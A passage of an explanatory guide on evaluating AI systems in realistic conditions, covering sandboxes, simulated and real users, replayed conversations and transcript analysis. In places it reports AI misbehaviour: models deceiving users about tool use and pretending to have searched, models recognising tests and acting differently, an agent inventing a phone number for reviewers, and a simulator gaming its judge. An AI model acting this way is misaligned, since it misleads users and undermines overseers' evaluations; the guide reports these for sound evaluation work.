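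The sandbox will include only the details that somebody thought to mention to its designers. If nurses at the hospital routinely share one login because signing in takes too long, and nobody tells the designers, each nurse in the sandbox will have her own account and the logs will be tidier than real ones. Brinberg and McGrath's objection to furnishing a laboratory to look like real life also applies here. As a simple precaution, two or three people who do the job can try the sandbox and list everything that differs from an ordinary shift. The evaluator can then decide which differences could change the result.

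### The metrics hub

The second part of FRAME's design, the metrics hub, converts traces into indicators for people deciding whether and how to deploy a system. It groups these indicators into six families.

| Family | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| System usage and reach | How many participants use the system, how often and for which tasks |
| Task and interaction patterns | Errors, rework, workarounds, over-reliance, effort spent checking output |
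| Access and performance across contexts | Success in different languages and dialects, compatibility with assistive technology |
| Risk and harm signals in routine use | When misleading answers appear, how long people take to correct them, binge-like use |
| Organisational value and return on investment | Speed of decisions, rework, appeals, complaints |
| Downstream cultural and societal impact | Changes over repeated studies in how participants find information or defer to the system |

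A sandbox is well suited to measuring interaction patterns, differences in access and risk signals, because they occur within a session. Usage is harder to measure there. When FRAME recruits people to carry out a task with an AI system available, how often they use it depends partly on the instructions, and may be a poor guide to whether they would use it on a busy workday. An organisation's own logs are a better source for that.

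Organisational value is harder still. A recreated benefits office has no real claimants, so nobody appeals against its decisions. Schwartz and Waters propose to link participants' behaviour to the organisation's existing indicators but don't explain how they would do so without its data. The organisation could do the linking itself. If the sandbox shows that staff miss a certain error in 10% of the cases that contain it, and the office knows from its files that half of these missed errors lead to appeals, it can expect about 50 appeals for every 1,000 cases containing the error.

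### Sponsors and independence

Organisations pay to take part. They can fund trials of a system they are considering, help assemble specialist panels, or license the community models and detailed metrics. FRAME intends to publish some headline indicators from each family on public dashboards and offer sponsors more detailed views.

Sponsors may pose questions, but the university's policies govern the methods, the analysis and the decision to publish. *Real-World AI Evaluation* calls this a strict firewall. The university is the host and doesn't benefit commercially. Civitaas Insights, a company with which Schwartz and Waters are both affiliated, manages the project.

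Such a firewall prevents a sponsor from changing a bad result, but a sponsor that chooses the question can still avoid tests likely to produce one. The seller of a customer-service chatbot could pay for trials on refunds, which the chatbot handles well, and none on complaints. FRAME could reduce this risk by announcing every sponsored trial and its scenarios before the trial begins, so that readers can see what the trials left out and which results were never published.

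### What FRAME has yet to publish

The March paper contains no trial results, nor does it give formulas, data formats or standards for the six families. Schwartz and Waters left these out deliberately and say that members will publish metrics as they validate them. In November 2026 Virginia State University's *FRAME*, the project's web page, described the same sandbox and hub, also without trial results.

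An evaluator can therefore borrow the structure, especially the shared scenarios and the combination of logs and participants' reports, but she will have to write her own formulas. For example, she might measure "rework" by dividing the minutes a participant spends changing the AI's output by the total time on the task. She should settle these definitions before the trial, because a system can look good or bad depending on whether rework includes the time spent reading.

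### The product or the programming interface

A builder first decides how participants and scripts will reach the AI system. Most people use a chatbot through a website or an app. Developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send messages to the model. The API makes it easy to do thousands of scripted runs, but the consumer product may add instructions, web search and filters that the API leaves out.

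This caused a dispute during the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, and published interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The testers took common election questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and submitted them word for word. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

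In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. No voters took part, so these figures don't show how many people were misled.

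According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web version.

Both statements could be true, depending on how many questions the testers repeated. Suppose Claude's real error rate was 33% through the API and 20% on the web. The testers would need about 180 questions through each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the web rate was 30%, they would need about 3,800. So if they repeated only a few dozen questions, they could have found "comparable" results even if the safeguards make a substantial difference.

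Meta had made a similar objection in 2024, after researchers tested five chatbots on election questions. It told CBS News that the researchers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that when Meta gave the same prompts to its public product, Meta AI, the product mostly directed users to authoritative sources. Evaluators who want to avoid this dispute should test both the developer model and the public product before they publish.

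The general rule is to test the system that users will use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), recommends reaching the system the way end users do and reproducing its tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. It gives the API as an example of realistic access, which suits a company whose own application will reach the model through the API, but not a study of voters who open a chatbot on their phones.

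In a combined study, the choice also affects the comparison between the arms. If participants use the website and the script uses the API, a difference in scores may come from the filters rather than the participants. The simplest solution is to use the same route for both. If the product's terms don't allow automated access, the evaluator can have somebody type 180 of the scripted messages into the website on the same day as the scripted run, which takes six hours at two minutes each. Each message should start in a fresh session unless the study also tests the chatbot's memory.

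### Testing inside a company's systems

An evaluator may also be able to test a system where it is already running. Singapore's assurance pilot, in which specialist testers examined companies' generative AI applications, shows how difficult this can be. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on the pilot and accompanies 17 case studies.

Ten of the testers had their own testing platforms but found it difficult to install them inside the company's network in the short time available. They could still use these platforms if the company gave them access to the application through an API or shared suitably anonymised inputs and outputs. In at least two cases, the company gave the tester access to a staging environment, a working copy of the application where staff try out changes before releasing them.

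Participants reported several other obstacles:

- Confidentiality, security and privacy rules restricted access to test data, to the hidden instructions that steer the application, and sometimes to the application itself.
- Some connections were slow or could handle only limited traffic.
- Testers often couldn't see the intermediate steps inside the application, such as which documents it had retrieved, so they had trouble finding the cause of an error.
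- They needed experts to supply correct answers and check the automated scoring.
- The same application gave different answers to the same input, which made results hard to reproduce.
- Realistic test data that also covered unusual cases and attacks was hard to find or create.

Many of the tests took the companies and testers 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Much of the time went on deciding what to test and how. Two testers ran tens or even hundreds of thousands of test cases, but most ended up with only a few hundred. If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

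A recreated workplace avoids the problems of network access and confidential data, but it doesn't provide realistic data or experts, and the evaluator has to build the application's surroundings from scratch. A staging environment is often a good compromise. The company's own staff can work there with invented customers in the real application, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the screens look like.

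Singapore AISI adds two requirements that partly conflict. The test should reproduce how the system connects to its tools and other services, but it must not affect live systems. For a chatbot that issues refunds, the evaluator can replace the payment service with a stand-in that returns the same messages but moves no money. The stand-in should sometimes fail, as real payment services do, and the evaluator should check whether the chatbot tells the customer that a failed refund has gone through.

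The logging system needs its own test. On the Tampere platform, the development and deployed versions logged events differently, and the lightweight database ran into limits when several users wrote to it at once. Waseem and colleagues accepted such limits in a prototype, but in a study with 200 simultaneous participants, they could cause traces to be lost. Penda's consultation aid in Nairobi slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, a fault that earlier testing hadn't revealed. The evaluator can look for both problems by having a script imitate 200 participants for an hour, then checking that the log contains every message.

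### General or specialist participants

Testers should be the kind of people who will use the system, whether those are members of the public or specialists such as dispatchers. Specialists cost more and are harder to find, but most scenarios for a dispatch system need dispatchers, because other people can't tell a sensible route from a poor one.

Suppose an evaluator has $20,000 to pay participants. She can recruit 1,000 members of a general panel at $20 a session or 200 nurses at $100. If half the participants miss an error, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the general panel and 7 for the nurses. If the tool is meant for nurses, their result is more informative despite being less precise, because it describes the tool's intended users.

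She can often divide the work. Members of a general panel can judge whether a delay notice tells them when their parcel will arrive, and dispatchers can handle the routing. If she isn't sure whether expertise matters, she can give the same scenario to 30 people from each group. A large difference between the groups would show that it does, but a small one wouldn't prove that they are interchangeable.

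FRAME plans to use standing panels, which make recruitment faster. But someone who has taken part in ten studies knows that chatbots make mistakes and that researchers sometimes plant them. If the same people return every three months, they may catch a larger share of errors even though the system hasn't changed. Replacing a quarter of the panel each time would let the evaluator compare newcomers with experienced members and see how much of a trend is due to practice.

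### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

Some situations are too dangerous to create even in a sandbox. *Real-World AI Evaluation* gives the example of severe emotional dependence on an AI system, which researchers can't ethically bring about. They can instead use a proxy scenario, a safer situation that stands in for the one they want to study. NIST's pilot also relied on proxy tasks.

A harmless task is a good substitute if people make the same kind of decision for the same reasons and the AI system behaves in the same way. Designers tend to concentrate on the people and forget the system.

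An evaluator may want to test whether parents will follow a chatbot's wrong advice about how much medicine to give a child. The evaluator might ask participants to mix plant food instead, using chatbot instructions with a deliberate error that the label on the bottle contradicts. Both tasks involve reading an instruction, measuring a liquid and perhaps checking a label, but people have less reason to check when only a houseplant is at risk. The chatbot may also add warnings to advice about children's medicine but not to advice about plant food, so the test would leave out an important safeguard.

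A closer proxy uses a fictional child, a real medicine label and a syringe filled with water. Nobody swallows anything, but participants still ask the chatbot about medicine and understand the consequences a real error would have.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*, which FRAME's paper cites. Explainable AI systems give reasons for their output. Researchers often test these explanations by asking people to predict what the AI will decide, although in practice people need to make good decisions with its help. Buçinca and colleagues found that neither people's results on the prediction task nor their ratings of trust and preference predicted how well they made actual decisions. The prediction task had seemed reasonable because someone who understands an AI system ought to use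 it better.

An evaluator can check a proxy task by running it alongside the closest safe version of the real task and changing the same feature in both. For example, half the participants in each task might see a reminder to read the label.

| Participants who catch the planted error | Plant food | Water in a syringe for a fictional child |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reminder | 40% | 70% |
| With a reminder | 65% | 75% |

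The reminder's effect is 25 percentage points in the plant-food task and 5 in the medicine task. A developer who relied on the plant-food task would greatly overestimate the reminder's effect in the medicine task. If the medicine figures had been 70% and 94%, plant food would still have been the wrong task for estimating how many people catch errors, but it might have been good enough for choosing between designs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gap between the two effects in the table, the evaluator needs about 170 people in each of the four groups, or 680 in total. That is a lot for one study, but reasonable for a proxy she intends to use for years.

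When a more realistic test would be unsafe, a researcher can study people who are already in the situation. In the study by Phang and colleagues, some heavy ChatGPT users reported emotional dependence that no researcher had caused. Such users should score higher than occasional users on a proxy task that measures dependence. This comparison is weaker evidence, since heavy users differ from others in many ways, but if they don't score higher, the task probably doesn't measure dependence.

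Automated proxies need the same scrutiny. Schwartz and Waters criticise safety filters that look for words such as "self-harm", because these filters react the same way to a public health campaign as to a person in crisis. A chatbot passes such a filter by avoiding certain words, which is poor evidence that it helped someone.

### Silent running

A system that does well in the sandbox still hasn't been tested on real cases. The safest next step is to run it silently on real inputs while staff work as usual without seeing its outputs. Penda did this with the clinicians who had no access to its AI tool, so it knew what alerts they would have received.

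The imaginary rail company from the previous section could let its software rank 2,000 job applications while recruiters choose 200 people to interview as usual. Suppose the software's top 200 include 120 of the recruiters' choices. The company would then know how often the two disagree, but not whether the 80 people only the software picked were good candidates, because no one interviewed them. It could learn more by also interviewing 20 of those 80, chosen at random, without telling the interviewers which candidates came from the software.

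Before the silent run begins, the company needs a rule for what to do if the hidden output reveals something serious. In a hospital, for instance, the software might flag signs of a stroke in a patient the staff had sent home. Someone independent of the evaluation should review such alerts quickly and be able to intervene, even though each intervention slightly contaminates the comparison.

The rail company's main worry was that recruiters would accept the top-ranked candidates by default. Silent running can't test this because recruiters don't see the ranking, so the company has to show it to them.

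### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Software that filters job applicants is high-risk under the EU AI Act, as Ahern notes, so a company that wants to test it on real applicants before putting it on the market has to follow special rules. It can apply to a regulatory sandbox. The 2024 Act required member states to establish these by 2 August 2026. It can also test outside one under Article 60, which covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education. As adopted in 2024, the Act sets these main conditions:

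- The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and no more than six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
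- People who take part give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their personal data. There is a limited exception for law enforcement.
- Suitably qualified people oversee the test.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act and delaying its requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider should check the consolidated text before setting a start date.

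The rail company needs applicants' consent, and those who agree may be more confident or more comfortable with technology than those who refuse, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. The company should ask everyone first, then randomly choose half of those who agree and show recruiters the ranking only for that half. If 100 applicants a month agree, six months will provide 300 in each half, just enough to detect a change from 30% to 20%.

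The company also has to keep its decisions reversible. It can't easily undo a rejection once it has hired someone else, so a recruiter should review each rejection before the letter goes out. To test whether recruiters notice wrong rankings, the company should plant them only in the sandbox, with invented applicants, because a real applicant could lose a job.

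## Running the automated arm

The automated arm can run at scale using fixed scripts, simulated users, or real conversations replayed on a new model. Each method keeps a different part of the context in which people use a system.

| Source of scale | What it keeps of real use | Main cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Whatever its author put into the messages | Writing the messages and the scoring sheet | How a conversation develops |
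| Simulated user | A goal, and replies that depend on the system's answers | A second model, and human sessions to check it | Whether people would reply in the same way |
| Replay | Real users' words and the conversation up to one answer | Getting past conversations and permission to use them | What the user would have done after a different answer |

### Fixed scripts

In scripted runs, every version of the system gets the same messages, so a change in the score must come from the system, its randomness or the scoring. This makes scripts the best choice for checking an update.

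Scripts work less well for conversations, because the author has to write the second message before seeing the first answer. If a shop's chatbot replies to a refund request by asking for the order number, a script that continues with "Thanks, how long will it take?" no longer makes sense. The author can write branches, but three kinds of answer at each of four turns already produce 81 paths.

Scripts can also miss effects that build up over time, such as growing reliance on an AI system, as *Real-World AI Evaluation* points out.

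### Goals, personas and stopping rules

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation, one message at a time, after reading the system's latest answer. Setting one up takes four steps:

1. **Goal.** The evaluator writes down what the user wants and the facts the user knows, such as a name and an order. The system under test never sees this description.
2. **Persona.** She may add a description of the person, such as their patience or way of writing.
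3. **Conversation.** The two models take turns. If the system uses tools, such as a customer database, she supplies a test copy or has another model invent the results.
4. **Stopping rule.** The simulator produces an agreed marker when it has finished, and the software ends the conversation at a fixed limit if the marker never comes.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) took their simulated users' goals from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model summarised what each user wanted. In one version of the simulator, they also drew a persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers, at random from a pool. They capped each simulated conversation at five user messages, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations.

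Simulators often fail to end conversations. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) told several general-purpose models to play users and end the conversation with a marker. GPT-5.6-Sol produced the marker in 49.8% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 21.8%.

The stopping rule also determines whether a simulation can provide any evidence about giving up. If the simulator may stop only when it has met its goal, no simulated user gives up. If the evaluator tells it to leave after two useless answers, the rate at which it leaves depends on the number she picked. She has to observe real people to find out how many useless answers they tolerate.

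### The same tasks with real and simulated people

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. In this benchmark, an AI agent (a model that can take actions with tools) handles customer requests for an airline or online shop, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They ran the same agent with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The margin of error on the human figure is about 4 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain a gap of 14, although the highest of 31 results will always look somewhat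 extreme.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent always failed with a simulated customer to those it always completed. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50%. They then recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, defined by country and, within the United States, by age and dialect, though one group had only 22. Each person did four tasks, and the success rate with US participants was 45.2%.

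These averages are close, but the differences at individual levels are larger, averaging 15.1 points. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of this would happen even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five runs each. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way, though it is based on only three tasks.

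Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite, and each measured other differences. The simulator in the table is GPT-4o.

| Measure | Study | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages with a polite expression | Seshadri and colleagues | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| Messages of three words or fewer | Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% |
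| Messages that express uncertainty | Zhou and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Messages that switch to another approach | Zhou and colleagues | 8.4% | 19.1% |
| Messages that ask a question | Seshadri and colleagues | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Failed conversations in which the user was at fault | Seshadri and colleagues | 62.2% | 40.0% |

One real customer who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, answered "I am not sure" when it asked which order this was, and needed eight turns. The simulator gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. When the agent looked up the wrong flight booking, a real customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while the simulator apologised and suggested an alternative.

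The last row matters most to a developer. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones, where some people misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might never design for the mistakes customers make.

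The size of the error also depends on who the users are. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

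In both studies, people were paid to play customers and had no parcel or flight of their own at stake, so real customers may be less patient. Zhou and colleagues told participants to end the conversation when they thought the task had finished, and didn't report how often people gave up, so the evidence on this is missing. The human results are a better standard than the simulated ones, but they still don't come from ordinary use.

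A stronger model isn't necessarily a better simulated user. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100, on which one group of people scores 92.7 when compared with another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, a model's general ability did not reliably predict its score.

More detailed instructions don't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks it became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling their simulator to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups it represented worst.

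### Training simulators on human conversations

The alternative to instructions is to train a model on messages that people wrote. General-purpose models are trained to be helpful assistants, and they still behave like assistants when they play the customer. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone who searches for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier could still tell real and simulated sessions apart after every change the researchers made to the prompt, but changing the model's weights removed the difference on the researchers' measures.

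Training a simulator on human data can also make it hard for people to distinguish from a real user. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators read pairs of dialogues, one from a real user and one from a simulator, and picked the one they thought was human. They were right over 98% of the time when the simulator was a general-purpose model, but 49.5% of the time when it was trained on human data, which is no better than guessing.

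A simulated customer must sound human and also give the agent the information it needs. If it leaves out the order, for example, the agent looks worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why the four specially trained simulators in their comparison produced lower success rates than humans did. Those simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, so training had not closed the gap.

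Gul and colleagues tried to fix this with UserLM-2.0. They first trained a small model on WildChat, then rewarded it for both conveying every part of its goal and passing as human. A second model judged whether the messages looked human, and the researchers retrained this judge every 25 steps. Without this retraining, the simulator soon learned to get past that particular judge by writing fewer, longer messages.

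A simulated conversation counted as valid if it ended properly, avoided basic faults such as repetition, covered at least 80% of the goal and passed as human. UserLM-2.0 met this standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Real conversations met it 80.2% of the time. When goals had seven parts, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6%, compared with 82% for real conversations.

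Passing as human is also easier here than it sounds, because fooling any one of three detectors is enough. The researchers trained the strictest detector separately for each simulator. On average, it gave real conversations a 96.4% probability of being real and those from UserLM-2.0 a 9.4% probability.

Gul and colleagues estimate that the new simulator costs $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Most of the $205.20 is spent on conversations that fail the validity test. An evaluator who doesn't mind stilted messages would pay GPT-5.6-Sol's price of about $14 per 100 conversations, or $140 for a run of a thousand, so price alone is a weak reason to switch for a run of that size.

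Suh and colleagues ran a more practical test, using simulated users to train assistants. They trained one small assistant with a role-playing model as its user and another with a simulator trained on human messages, then had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the second assistant to the untrained original 58% of the time and to the first assistant 57% of the time. The first assistant did no better than the original, at 51%. The simulator therefore learned something from human messages that matters to real users. The study doesn't show that the simulator would predict an agent's success rate, and UserLM-2.0 has so far worked only in plain chat, without tools or files.

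Training has closed much of the gap in style between simulated and real users, and some of the gap in behaviour. But the evidence doesn't yet justify reporting a success rate with simulated users as the rate to expect with people. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients did much better than the real participants.

### Screening versions with simulated customers

Simulated users can still help an evaluator choose which versions to test on people. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with a large customer base in Brazil, uses them for this. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

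One study compared four versions of a chatbot that answers questions about card deliveries, using 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74, but with only four versions it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The simulation predicted the scores less accurately than the ranking. The worst version had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with customers.

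The simulated customers also talked too much. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of conversations, and simulated ones in 22.4%.

A batch of 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes, so Nubank could test 29 configurations of a successor chatbot in over 16,000 conversations. One candidate failed to retrieve a card's status in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model in use. Engineers reduced these failures before any customer encountered them. In the live test that followed, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 8.82 percentage points higher with the new model, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

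The live test shows that the new model was better at this, and the simulation helped Nubank find that model. Nubank didn't try another method in parallel, so it is unknown whether one would have found an equally good model. The simulation also used made-up results for most tool calls, so it couldn't reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

### Replaying real conversations

Replay avoids the problem of inventing a user. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

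1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing names and other identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
5. Count each known kind with a fixed grading prompt, and treat the rate as a forecast.
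6. After the release, apply the same prompts to real traffic and compare.

Suppose a user tells a health chatbot about a rash, the old model suggests a cream, and the user asks where to buy it. If the new model instead asks how long the rash has lasted, the user's recorded question no longer fits. The user can't answer the new model, because the conversation took place months ago. Williams and colleagues therefore replace only one answer and discard everything after it. Even that answer still follows a conversation that the old model helped shape.

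In early experiments, continuing the conversations for several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. That makes sense for misbehaviour a grader can see in a single answer, but the result doesn't extend to over-reliance or giving up, which are things the user does.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, before looking at the outcome. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 54%. That comparison covers only the categories for which OpenAI had such prompts.

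Assuming that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay did better than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, replay did better in 8, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 11% of the time.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live product, and the age of the conversations mattered less. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

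Conversations that involve tools are hard to copy, because a file or web page may have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model shouldn't act on live systems. For coding work by its own staff, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools. That model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. The imitation was good enough that a model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time.

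Replay is also limited by its sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI left out business customers, users who hadn't allowed the company to use their data, and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

Outsiders without such logs can replay WildChat. Predictions made this way were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data, and they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. An organisation with its own chatbot is in a better position because it can replay its own logs. With students' permission, for example, a school could replay last term's quizzes with a new model and count the answers it marks wrongly, then use the observation arm to see whether students notice such errors.

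### Tests that a model recognises

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own sessions into tests and real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of sessions from each kind of conventional test as tests, often because of giveaways such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to only 5.38% of real conversations. On this and two related measures, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

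Realistic messages therefore remove one reason for a model to behave differently, though an evaluator still can't be sure that it behaves the same. It also helps if simulated users write like people, since a customer who explains everything in perfect paragraphs may give the test away. An evaluator can check for this in the same way, by asking a model to sort her simulated conversations from her real ones.

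### Close reading of a few long runs

Some tasks take an agent days and cost too much to repeat thousands of times. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent one long, messy task, usually in the real world, and closely examining what it did. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

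In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant writing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing Apple's review. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The log also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for the reviewers, which a pass/fail result would not have shown.

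A single success shows that the agent can do the task under favourable conditions, but it gives very little information about how often the agent will succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, and five in five with a rate as low as 48% (the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals). A few runs also can't establish which agent is better. If one agent succeeds five times out of five and another succeeds twice out of five, the difference isn't statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim to measure reliability or rank agents, and regard such runs mainly as early warnings of what may soon become common.

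The interventions can also make an agent look more independent than it was. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording each intervention and the cost, and releasing the logs so that others can check them.

In a combined study, these runs are most useful for finding behaviour to count. An evaluator who reads about the invented phone number can give the agent 500 forms, each missing a detail, and record how often it makes one up. She can then show some of the completed forms to the people they concern and see whether anyone notices the made-up details.

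### Searching transcripts

Even one long run can be too much for a person to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent delegated work to 79 assistants, and together they generated 13 million tokens (words or parts of words), which would take roughly 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Transect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, divides such a transcript into phases and puts them on a timeline. The evaluator first describes the task and defines the kinds of activity she wants to find. Simple programs then extract facts from the log, such as how many tokens each step used, and language models label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the passage it is based on. Docent, another tool, works more like an assistant that answers questions about a set of transcripts,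 whereas Transect applies the same written definitions to every run.

In the example, the timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to generate hypotheses. A reader of the finished paper could easily have missed this.

These tools leave the evaluator with many choices, and she may settle on those that produce an interesting result. With three judge models, three sets of definitions and two ways of dividing the transcript, she could run 18 analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 60%. The real figure would be lower because the analyses overlap, but she should still choose one analysis before she sees any results, and report the results of the others too.

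Transect can query the same model several times or compare different models. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement shows only that the labels are stable, since every judge may make the same mistake. A person therefore has to read a sample, including passages in which the tool found nothing. If the reader checks 60 of those at random and finds no missed cases, the tool may still be missing something in up to 5% of all such passages. More labels from one run don't substitute for more runs.

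### Checks before trusting the results

Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators and checking the results against a smaller set run with people, which should cover every subject area and both easy and hard tasks. With thousands of simulated conversations, about 100 human ones give a good chance of detecting a gap between the two as large as the 14 points in their study. The participants should resemble the intended users, since a simulator can represent one group well and another poorly. Conversations that the evaluator used to improve the simulator don't count as a check on it.

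The researcher should compare how the simulator and real users behave, as well as how often they succeed. If people write ten words at a time and the simulator writes forty, matching success rates may be a coincidence. When she is choosing between versions, she should also check that both arms rank them in the same order.

In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent's success rate varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between single runs of two agents is weak evidence that one is better. Changing the simulator model while keeping the same agent raised the rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. An evaluator comparing two agents should therefore run each one repeatedly with at least two simulators and check whether the same agent does better with each.

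Repeating the same scenarios is no substitute for adding new ones. If success rates differ between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 20 scenarios has a standard error of almost 7 points, however many repeats each one gets. With 200 scenarios, the standard error is about 2 points.

The evaluator should record the versions of the system under test, the simulator and the judge, with their prompts, settings and dates. A product name isn't enough, since Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within the life of one release than between one release and the next. To detect such changes, the evaluator can run the same 50 scripted messages several times on both the first and last day of the study. She should also keep the original transcripts and labels, because a judge may label the same transcript differently on a second run.

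## Observing people at work with the system

An hour of observation costs far more than an hour of scripted runs, so the evaluator should decide before she starts whom to watch, how long to stay and what to record.

### People who use AI and people who avoid it

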